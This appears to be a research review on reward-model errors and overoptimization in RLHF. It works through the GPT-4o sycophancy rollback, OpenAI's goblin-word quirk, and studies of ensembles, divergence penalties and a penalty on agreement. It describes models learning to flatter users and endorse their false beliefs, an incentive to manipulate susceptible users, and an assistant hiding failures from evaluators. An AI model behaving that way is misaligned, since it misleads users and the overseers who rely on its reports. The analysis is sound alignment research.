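In April 2025 OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users, and had to withdraw the change within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published on 29 April, described the updated model as overly flattering and said that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI gave more detail about the training on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Lambert's RLHF course lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s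 Bad Reputation* includes an example in which a user claimed to be both a god and a prophet, and the model praised the claim as powerful.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because they can favour agreeable answers.

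The theory of reward tilt shows how a change of weights could do this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that on prompts containing a false belief the primary signal gives agreeing answers a tilt of −1 and user ratings give them a tilt of +1.5. Suppose also that β = 2 and the base policy agrees 10% of the time. If user ratings have 30% of the total weight, the combined tilt is −0.25 and agreement falls to about 6%. If they have 50%, the tilt is +0.25 and agreement rises to about 15%. A modest change in the weights can therefore be enough to reverse the direction of training.

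OpenAI's checks before launch gave conflicting results. Offline tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and an A/B test with a small group of users suggested that they liked the new model. Some expert testers, who talked to the model at length, reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, though some were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It launched the model because of the user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

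OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the 27th it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good.

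Lambert treats the episode as overoptimization. He suspects that reinforcement learning always improves whichever objective is easiest to move, and that the user-feedback signal was the easiest. This is plausible, but OpenAI's account emphasizes the choice of rewards at least as much. OpenAI changed the signals and their balance, and it didn't report training harder against the old ones. The error was in a mostly useful signal, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI has published neither the model's weights nor measurements of sycophancy at different stages of training, so outsiders can't tell whether lighter optimization against the same mixture of signals would have been harmless.

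People who give thumbs-up ratings also wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues conjectured that this would make a preference for agreement stronger. Using simulated feedback, Williams, Carroll and colleagues argue in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025) that training on such ratings also gives a model an incentive to manipulate the users most susceptible to it. Carroll and the other critics of the reading experiment also distinguish users' ratings from paid annotators' judgements. They accept that training on user ratings has misled people in real products, but doubt that the experiment shows how often training on annotators' judgements does.

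### Goblins

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described a reward error that was clearly not a shared belief. The company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere.

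OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a dedicated reward signal, meant to encourage a playful style. When its researchers compared answers to the same task, they found that this signal tended to score those with creature words higher than those without in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. OpenAI doesn't say whether human judgements trained the signal. Creature mentions increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because it reused the model's answers as training examples for later models, which strengthened the habit each time.

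This looks more like optimization exploiting residual error than the GPT-4o update does. The designers wanted playfulness, the signal probably rewarded it, and a small unintended bonus for one kind of word grew into a noticeable habit. It also supports the idea that a policy can generalize a rewarded habit well beyond the prompts where it was rewarded. But OpenAI published no figures on the signal's accuracy, and the reuse of old answers was a second cause besides optimization.

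### Which errors do people notice?

Anyone can spot a goblin in an answer about databases, and a program can count them, but a reader can spot an answer that endorses a false belief only if they already know the belief is false. The evaluators most likely to reward such an answer are those who share the belief, and they have no reason to report it. This suggests that errors correlated with evaluators' beliefs are harder for them to notice than errors like the goblins, but no study here compares the two directly. The A/B test of GPT-4o is consistent with this inference, because the users who tried the sycophantic model liked it. So is the programming experiment, in which people's extra effort didn't improve their verdicts.

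The time OpenAI took to respond fits it less well. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within about four days, but the creature words lasted from November until at least the following spring. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, so it inherited the habit. The GPT-4o update was extreme, and outsiders could easily see that its conversations were absurd even when the users in them were pleased. A model that quietly accepts a wrong date would attract much less attention. The goblins also seemed harmless at first, so OpenAI had less reason to hurry.

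People can also reward a flaw they can see. According to Lambert, Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Chatbot Arena in April 2025, tuned to appeal to the site's voters with long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. It ranked second, while the version Meta released, which had a more reasonable tone, later ranked far lower.

Developers sometimes look for exploited errors with a second reward model. Lambert describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers split their human preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimized a policy against one and scored it with both. If the first model's score rises more than the second's, the policy has exploited errors specific to the first. But a preference for agreement shared by the whole pool of evaluators would appear in both halves and raise both scores together, so the check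 would miss it.

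## Does a more accurate reward model leave less to exploit?

Pairwise accuracy can hide the errors that matter most, because the labels may be wrong and because optimization concentrates on whichever answers score highest.

### Accuracy against the labels and against the truth

Suppose 73% of evaluators prefer an answer that puts the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1987 to one that gives the correct year. A reward model that scores the wrong answer higher matches 73% of the labels for that pair, and one that scores the correct answer higher matches only 27%. A developer who picks the reward model with the higher test accuracy will therefore pick the one that learned the evaluators' mistake. A larger test set from the same evaluators would only make the developer more confident in that choice.

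No reward model can match more than 73% of the labels on this pair, so some of the gap between a typical accuracy and 100% comes from evaluators disagreeing with one another. The gap is wide in practice. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used four public reward models that scored from 65.4 to 90.9 on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of labelled pairs. An error that affects one pair in a hundred is easy to miss among so many other mismatches with the labels.

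### A reward model that is 99.1% accurate

Suppose the user holds a false belief on 5% of prompts, and the base policy agrees with it 10% of the time and corrects it otherwise. The reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly, except that on these prompts it always scores agreeing answers above correcting ones. It therefore misranks only pairs with one answer of each kind, which make up 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of random pairs on these prompts and 0.9% of pairs overall. This makes the reward model 99.1% accurate against the truth. If the evaluators who labelled the test set also favour agreement on these prompts, it is 100% accurate against their labels.

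On the false-belief prompts, best-of-n picks an agreeing answer with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ, as in the earlier example, which is 34% at n = 4, 81% at n = 16 and 99.9% at n = 64. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of 3.2 nats by the usual formula, about a third of what Gao and colleagues reached.

The average true reward would not reveal the problem either. If true reward is normally distributed, picking the best of 64 responses raises it by about 2.3 standard deviations on the 95% of prompts where the reward model ranks responses perfectly. The overall average would still rise unless agreeing with the false belief lowered true reward by more than 40 standard deviations on each false-belief prompt. A developer who plotted gold reward against KL divergence, as in the scaling experiments, would see a curve that never turns down.

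A much less accurate reward model could do better on these prompts. The reward model in the earlier worked example had 85% accuracy and independent, normally distributed errors, which favour neither agreeing nor correcting answers. If corrections are better by some fixed margin, best-of-n with that model would agree with the user less than 10% of the time for any n above 1. However, it would give worse answers than the 99.1% model on all the other prompts.

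Suppose a developer improves the 99.1%-accurate model so that it overrates only one in ten agreeing answers, or 1% of all answers on the false-belief prompts, and ranks the other agreeing answers below the corrections. The model then misranks 1.8% of pairs on those prompts, and its overall accuracy is 99.91%.

| Answers sampled | Agreement, 99.1% accurate | Agreement, 99.91% accurate |
|---|---|---|
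| 4 | 34% | 4% |
| 16 | 81% | 15% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% |
| 256 | 100% | 92% |

The improved model is much safer at any fixed n, but it reaches the same 99.9% at about n = 670, which takes only 2.3 more nats (the natural logarithm of 10). Making this kind of error ten times rarer therefore allows a fixed amount of extra optimization before the risk returns to its old level, and a developer who responds to the better accuracy figure by optimizing harder can easily exceed that amount.

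Accuracy could also rise without changing the table. A reward model might have the same fault and also misrank a tenth of the pairs on ordinary prompts. Fixing all the ordinary errors would raise its accuracy from about 90% to 99.1%, but the policy would agree with false beliefs just as often as before.

### From average error to worst-case error

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low training error does not guarantee low regret, which is the true reward a policy loses compared with the best available policy. A calculation for a single prompt shows how low error and high regret can occur together.

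Let ε be the average size of the reward model's error over the base policy's answers. Suppose all of the error falls on a group of answers with total probability p. The reward model can then overrate those answers by ε/p without exceeding the average. A policy that gives only those answers, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of log(1/p) nats from the base policy. With K nats to spend, a policy can therefore reach answers that the reward model overrates by

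ε × exp(K)

If the average error is 0.01 points, the overestimate could be as large as 1.5 points at 5 nats and 220 points at 10 nats. Ruling out a one-point overestimate at 10 nats would require an average error below 0.00005 points.

A low enough average error ε guarantees low regret if every answer has at least some minimum probability p_min under the base policy. The answer with the highest proxy reward then falls short of the best answer by at most ε/p_min in true reward. This guarantee is useless for long text. A 500-token answer in which each token had a 50% chance has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵⁰, so ε would have to be even smaller than that to guarantee low regret.

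These are worst cases, in which the error is exactly where the optimizer will find it. An accurate reward model might instead have evenly spread errors, so a policy would gain little by moving toward any of them. We can't tell the two cases apart from average accuracy.

### When optimization can never hurt

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) looked for proxies that are safe however a policy is optimized. They call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the average proxy reward but lowers the average true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

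Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth twice as much. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either always or never clean a given room, but hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 point and is worth 1, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 and is worth 1.5.

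Language models sample their answers, so the second version of the example applies to them. For the set of all such policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. With a single prompt, a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of its answer probabilities, so the policies with the same average reward form a flat surface. If the surfaces for the proxy and the true reward are not parallel, some small change to the probabilities raises the average proxy reward and lowers the average true reward. The surfaces are parallel, with both rewards rising in the same direction, only if the proxy is a positive multiple of the true reward, plus a constant.

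A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still fall short of this standard. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards of 0, 1.5 and 2. A policy that always gives the middle answer averages 1.5 in proxy reward and 1 in true reward. A policy that gives the best answer 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time averages 1.2 on both. The first policy therefore has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than the second, even though the reward model has 100% pairwise accuracy.

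Considering only policies close to the best one does not help, because the proof needs only a set of policies with room for small changes in every direction. Skalse and colleagues state a second theorem, that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this theorem fails when the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) all lie on a single line, as they do for any two policies. The paper corrects the theorem by adding a condition.

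Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. The three-answer example supports them. Best-of-n with that reward model always picks the truly best of the answers it draws, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. With the same reward model, more optimization pressure never lowers the average true reward of the ideal policy from reinforcement learning either. That average changes in proportion to the covariance between proxy and true reward under the current policy, and this covariance cannot be negative if both rank the answers identically.

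A weaker guarantee may be enough in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the same definition to only two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for a repaired proxy. The proxy is unhackable for that pair if, when the optimal policy scores higher than the reference policy under the proxy, it scores at least as high under the true reward.

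### How much information a safe proxy would need

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much a designer would have to communicate to make a proxy safe under full optimization. In their model, an agent learns how its environment works and then chooses the policy whose outcomes have the highest average proxy reward. They compare this agent with two baselines. One is an agent that has no information about the environment or the designer's wishes, which is useless but mostly harmless. The other is a capable agent that fully optimizes an unrelated reward, which may do much worse because it can rearrange its surroundings in ways nobody wanted. They call an outcome catastrophic if the average true reward falls below a threshold V set between these two baselines.

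Their main theorem is a lower bound on the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

information ≥ (1/p) × KL(V ‖ q)

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. The number q is the average true reward from optimizing an unrelated proxy, plus half its standard deviation. The KL term compares two biased coins that come up heads with probabilities V and q.

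They explain the result with a simplified case. Each outcome is independently either safe or unsafe, and few are safe. The environment allows only a fraction p of the outcomes, and the designer does not know which ones. The outcomes can be divided into 1/p groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. For the proxy to be reliably safe, the outcome it scores highest within each group must be safe in most of the groups. Knowing which outcomes are safe in one group reveals nothing about the others, so the information needed for each group adds up.

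With V = 0.5 and q = 0.001, the KL term is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits. A label that compares two answers carries at most one bit, so it would take at least 4 million comparisons to supply that information through comparisons alone. The largest dataset in Aouad and colleagues' experiments had 300,000. Marklund and colleagues consider far larger quantities for an agent that maintains a company's software, where describing one outcome might take terabytes and the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

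This calculation probably overstates the problem for reward models because it assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, whereas reward models are useful because they generalize. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version of the result in which outcomes fall into known groups of equal value, so that p becomes the chance of reaching a whole group. They argue that p would still be tiny for their software agent, but this assumes that similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. Reward models also start out as pretrained language models, which already contain a lot of information about what people value, so comparisons don't have to supply all of it.

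The theorem also concerns agents judged by the outcomes they cause. A reward model for a chatbot usually scores the answer itself, so the bound doesn't show that such a reward model must fail. It does suggest a different way to count errors, because the information required grows with the number of different situations the agent might end up in, including ones too rare to affect average accuracy.

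Marklund and colleagues also prove that some proxy will do better than the harmless baseline if optimization is weak enough, however little information the designer can communicate. The result assumes that some of the harmless starting policies are better than others.

### What accuracy predicts in experiments

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of optimizing against it. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, each on the same comparisons with a different share of the labels flipped at random. They used each reward model in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the gain in gold reward from optimizing the proxy with the gain from optimizing the gold reward itself.

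More accurate proxies generally captured more of the possible gain, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n with 1,280 answers and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. But reward models with similar accuracy often gave quite different results. As best-of-n became stronger, the gold score hardly fell when the gold reward model was trained on unflipped labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy when the gold model was trained with 15% of labels flipped, even at similar accuracy. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, accuracy alone would determine how much of the gain in proxy reward was real, and 80% of the gain would be real for an 85% accurate reward model. Some of the measured combinations were clear exceptions to this relationship.

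Wen, Lou and colleagues also found that the most informative test pairs depend on the optimizer. For best-of-n, the best predictor of the result was accuracy on pairs that match a middling answer with a poor one. For PPO, it was accuracy on pairs that match a top answer with a middling one, which they attribute to PPO pushing the policy further toward highly ranked answers. This supports testing a reward model on the answers that optimization will reach.

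A moderate KL penalty also made accuracy more informative. In a separate set of PPO runs, the rank correlation rose from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.67 with a weight of 0.05, then fell to 0.63 at 0.10. However, as the penalty grew, the most accurate reward model became less likely to produce the best policy.

These results probably overstate how much accuracy helps. Errors from randomly flipped labels average out with more data. All ten reward models also learned from the same original comparisons, so any mistake shared by the evaluators who made them would appear in both the gold reward and the proxies.

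Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, varying the share of training prompts that came with pairs of the policy's own answers. The remaining prompts came with answers written by other models, taken from the public dataset UltraFeedback. A large reward model called ArmoRM supplied the gold reward and all the labels.

| Prompts with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
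|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The standard benchmark method is to choose the reward model with the highest accuracy on the public dataset. Of the five reward models, that one had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues report that reward models of this kind taught the policy poorly and tended to cause overoptimization.

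Wen, Lou and colleagues, by contrast, found that testing accuracy on answers from the model they later optimized had no consistent advantage. The difference may come from how each team created errors. Flipping labels at random makes a reward model worse on all kinds of answers, so almost any test set will show the decline. Changing the training answers makes it good on some kinds and bad on others, so the choice of test set matters.

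### The accuracy paradox

Some experiments appear to show that a highly accurate reward model produces a worse policy than a moderately accurate one. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained small T5 language models to write long answers to factual questions. They used PPO with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and varied the accuracy of each by changing how long they trained it. The accuracies ranged from 44% to 77%. On all three measures, the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy.

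Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models overfit and give less useful feedback. The evidence is weak, because they graded the policies with three other reward models that were only 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% accurate. These graders were hardly better than the best reward models in the experiment, so a policy could score well by matching the graders' mistakes. They also note that they used one dataset, small language models and a single type of reward model.

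Razin and colleagues offer a better-tested explanation for why an accurate reward model can give a worse policy. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. If a reward model gives nearly identical scores to all the answers a policy is likely to produce, training is slow. They prove that the time needed to gain a given amount of reward is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores.

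One test used a version of the gold reward with the differences between its scores compressed. Because their order was unchanged, this version was 100% accurate, but training on it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. Even the uncompressed gold reward did worse than an imperfect reward model in the first couple of passes through the data. With longer training, the gold reward under the imperfect models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

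The paradox is therefore mostly about the speed of optimization. In the ideal solution exp(r/β), halving every difference in score has the same effect as doubling β, so a reward model with compressed scores applies less optimization pressure. A developer who stops after a few passes may get a better policy from a less accurate reward model with more widely spaced scores, but this doesn't mean the more accurate model has more errors to exploit. Razin and colleagues found the opposite tendency, with policies trained with accurate reward models typically moving less far from the base policy to reach the same gold reward.

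The 2026 tests described earlier also suggest that accuracy plays a limited role. Accuracy predicted harm well in Gui and colleagues' study of up to 32 answers per prompt, but it could not distinguish Wang, Du and colleagues' two reward models, even though policies trained on them learned different faults.

### The case for better reward models

Accuracy protects against some errors, such as independent, normally distributed ones. Gao and colleagues' larger reward models also degraded more slowly under optimization. Skalse and colleagues observed in 2022 that developers who took some care had usually been able to avoid reward hacking. If a developer improves the reward model and keeps optimization at a fixed, moderate level, the policy will usually improve.

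These gains depend on the labels being correct, as they were by design in Gao and colleagues' experiments. With human labels, a larger network also reproduces the evaluators' shared mistakes more accurately. The larger public reward models that Shapira and colleagues measured favoured agreement about as often as the smallest, though the models also differed in other ways.

Better raters could remove the shared error, and a small improvement might be enough. In the 99.1% example, suppose 55% of the evaluators who trained the reward model preferred the agreeing answer in each mixed pair, which gives a reward tilt of 0.2. Best-of-64 would still pick an agreeing answer 99.9% of the time. If a tenth of all evaluators switched to preferring the correction, the share would fall to 45% and the tilt to −0.2. Best-of-64 would then pick an agreeing answer only if all 64 answers agreed with the user,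 which essentially never happens.

This change would affect about one label in 1,100 (a tenth of the labels on 0.9% of pairs). Overall accuracy would be nearly the same whether the policy almost always or almost never endorses the user's false belief. The policy's behavior would shift less sharply under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n.

Evaluators may favour agreement because they share the user's mistake or because corrections seem rude. Knowledgeable raters would help more in the first case than in the second. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train one reward model on expert labels and another on non-expert labels for the same answers, then compare how often each scores agreement above correction.

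## Which remedies reach errors that evaluators share?

Finding better evaluators is slow and expensive, so researchers have mostly tried remedies that use the evaluators they already have. They combine several reward models, limit how far the policy can move, or collect new labels during training. These methods reduce errors that vary between reward models, but they do much less about a preference for agreement that is present in all the labels. Removing that preference requires either changing the reward itself or using information the evaluators lack.

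### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. If one model overrates a strange answer by chance, the others probably don't, so the policy gains less from producing it.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters. They trained five much smaller reward models on identical data, varying only the random seed, which changed the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for variance. They repeated the tests with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

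In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles raised the gold reward over that of a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The gold reward never declined with the lowest-score rule or the variance penalty, but it did decline with plain averaging when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the lowest-score rule and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it completely. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which greatly lowered the gold reward.

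Training and running several reward models takes more compute than using one. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a single network with three scoring layers did about as well as three complete reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other ways to reduce compute, such as averaging the weights of several reward models into one, and cites work that stresses the need for diverse reward signals.

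In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences and got a more mixed result. They pretrained five versions of a language model from scratch at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each version. The 25 reward models for each task and size had almost the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

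Ensembles could therefore cancel some errors that did not show up in accuracy. When the task was summarizing Reddit posts, the summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat the base policy's 85.3% of the time, as judged by a still larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble of five models that shared a pretraining run and 90% for an ensemble of five from different runs.

Some errors remained in every member of the ensemble. The share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the human data to about 50% after training, for both the ensemble and three of its members. Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much from the original post. When training rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

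These shared errors had more than one source. Lists were equally common among the preferred and rejected answers, so the evaluators' choices don't explain them, and the reward models must have extrapolated in the same wrong way. For length and copying, the labels showed a slight preference, which training amplified. A grader trained on the same labels can share the errors it should catch. PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those preference labels, revealed more reward hacking than the larger reward model that was trained on them.

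The earlier worked example shows how much shared errors limit an ensemble. A single reward model has an error variance of 0.25, and the answer it scores highest out of 1,000 has an average true reward of 2.90. Averaging five models with independent errors cuts the variance to 0.05 and raises the true reward to 3.16. If the models share four fifths of their error variance, averaging cuts the variance only to 0.21, and the true reward rises to 2.95.

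An ensemble does not reduce a bonus for agreement that all its members share. If every member adds one point to agreeing answers, the average and lowest scores both rise by one point, and the variance among members stays the same. The bonus therefore adds as much to the reward tilt as it would in a single reward model, and the members' disagreement can't be used to detect it.

An ensemble might do better if its members learned from people with different beliefs. Suppose four fifths of evaluators prefer the agreeing answer 73% of the time, and the remaining fifth prefer the correction 73% of the time. A single reward model trained on all their votes learns a tilt of about 0.57 toward the agreeing answer. If a separate reward model is trained on each group and its scores are centred on zero, an ensemble that takes the lower of the two scores rates both answers equally.

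This rule gives a small group as much influence as a large one, which helps only if the small group is right. The members' scores must also share a zero point, which Bradley–Terry training leaves arbitrary, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the loss to set it. Their ensemble members, like those of Coste and colleagues, differed by random seed, so neither experiment tested members trained on different evaluators' judgments.

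### Staying close to the base policy

Developers can also stop optimizing before the errors start to lower the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop. It describes each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. A policy's average reward is the sum of those frequencies weighted by the rewards, so a reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of policies. The reward model's error is the angle between its direction and that of the true reward.

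Training moves in the proxy reward's direction until it reaches the boundary of what any policy can achieve, then follows that boundary. Each turn along the boundary takes the path further from the proxy's direction, so the proxy reward rises more slowly. Suppose the true reward could lie up to θ degrees from the proxy. Once the path is more than 90 − θ degrees from the proxy's direction, at least one possible true reward is falling, so the rule stops training. This happens when the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below sin θ times its steepest possible rate, which is half that rate for θ = 30 degrees.

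Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and random decision problems, not on language models. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. With it, the true reward never fell, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee fails if θ is larger than the developer assumed. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward. A developer who estimated it from the usual evaluators would miss every error those evaluators share.

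Early stopping also relies on optimization helping before it hurts. On a false-belief prompt with a positive tilt, agreement usually starts to rise immediately, so there is no good point to stop, though stopping sooner still limits the damage. The average over all prompts may never start to fall, as with the 99.1% accurate reward model.

Another option is to change the penalty for moving away from the original policy. A limit on KL divergence gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors, because a policy can make very rare answers more likely while barely increasing the divergence. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) recommend chi-squared (χ²) divergence instead. It averages the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one and subtracts one, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio.

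Their guarantee starts from the correlation r between proxy and true reward over the base policy's answers. With both rewards measured in standard deviations, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. No change of policy can raise the average remainder by more than the square root of the χ² divergence. Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward, so

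true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

In the worked example, r is 0.894. If the policy shifts towards high scores in the ideal way, this lower bound stays above zero until the average score has risen by about 1.6 standard deviations, which takes 1.3 nats. The true reward keeps rising long after that point, so the bound is conservative.

The two divergences treat rare and common answers very differently:

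| Change in the policy | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Answers scoring above 100 rise from one in a million to 1% | 0.08 nats | about 100 |
| Answers scoring above 10,000 rise from one in a trillion to 0.01% | under 0.002 nats | about 10,000 |
| Agreement with a false belief rises from 10% to 86% | 1.58 nats | about 6.4 |

The χ² penalty strongly discourages rare answers with enormous scores. It does little to discourage agreement, because the penalty targets answers that are unfamiliar to the base policy, which already agrees one time in ten.

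In their RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model's scores as the true reward. Without any penalty, the true reward fell from the base policy's 16.37 to 9.16. It was 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best χ² penalty, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs (0.27). In other environments they also trained a policy directly on the true reward for comparison, but they skipped this for RLHF because they found that enough optimization could hack the large reward model too.

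One recommendation for agents that act over many steps is to compare the situations a policy ends up in with those the base policy reaches, not just their choices at each step. In a simulation of insulin dosing, slightly lower doses added up to very different glucose levels. Penalizing differences in individual choices did not improve on the base policy, but penalizing differences in the resulting situations clearly did. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two penalties are the same.

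Keeping a model close to its starting point may not always be safer. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using DPO, with three strengths of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. They then trained each version further against the average score of three small reward models, using accuracy on school mathematics problems as the true reward. Their measure of cumulative damage rose with the strength of the DPO penalty, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

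This is weak evidence. Three settings would come out in increasing order one time in six by chance, so the reported significance (p < 0.05) cannot be right. The second-stage penalty also grew with the setting, so the three runs differed in more than their starting points. The damage measure counts only periods when proxy reward, relative to its starting value, was ahead of accuracy, and for most of training it was behind.

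Sahoo and colleagues' explanation also has problems. They argue that a stronger penalty narrows the range of answers a policy gives, which makes the reward model easier to exploit. But the three starting policies had nearly identical entropy, a measure of that range, and the proof in the paper's appendix shows that entropy rises with the penalty.

Stronger evidence comes from the 2026 experiment by Wang, Du and colleagues, in which an ordinary KL penalty kept the gold reward close to its peak. But a policy that stays near its starting point also keeps the faults it started with, such as the sycophancy that SmolLM3 already had before preference training.

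### Fresh labels between rounds

Instead of optimizing against one reward model throughout, developers can collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers, train a new reward model, and continue. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the benefit. One round that covers a distance d from the base policy gives a gold reward of d(α − β log d). If developers divide the same distance into k rounds, each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

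d(α − β log d) + β × d × log k

The last term is the predicted gain from fresh labels. With the earlier illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round peaks at a gold reward of 1.36, while four rounds over the same distance would give 3.24.

The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add together. Each round would then be as productive as the first, so the gold reward would grow without limit as k increased. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when rounds become too short, and they left testing repeated rounds to future work. They also note that fresh labels do not change α, so these labels don't help with the ordinary noise that selection picks up.

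A 2025 experiment by Razin and colleagues supports the basic idea. Reward models trained on the policy's own answers ranked such answers more accurately than those trained only on other models' answers. The labels came from a gold reward model, so the experiment could not show what happens when the labellers are wrong.

If the same evaluators label every round, each new set of labels contains their shared preferences. Suppose 55% of them prefer the answer that agrees with the user, so the reward model scores it about 0.2 higher, and each round reweights answers by exp(4r), where r is the reward. Each round then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.8), or about 2.2. A policy that starts at 10% agreement reaches 20% after one round and 73% after four. Fresh labels let developers optimize further without exploiting the reward model's scattered errors, but the extra optimization makes the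 policy more sycophantic.

New labels can still help with one kind of shared mistake, a wrong belief about what the policy does. In the software-installation example from Lang and colleagues, evaluators who learned that the assistant hides failures would score an empty log lower in the next round, but they couldn't learn this from the log alone.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward directly. Among all policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the base policy does, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimized policy. They prove that there is exactly one, and that it is the ideal solution of the standard objective with the reward

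r − λA

on prompts that contain a false belief, where A is 1 for agreeing answers and 0 for the rest. The smallest sufficient penalty is

λ = max{0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)}

A larger β means more optimization pressure, and m₁/m₀ is the factor by which optimization multiplies the odds of agreement. The penalty multiplies m₁ by exp(−βλ), and this value of λ exactly cancels the increase. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, no penalty is needed.

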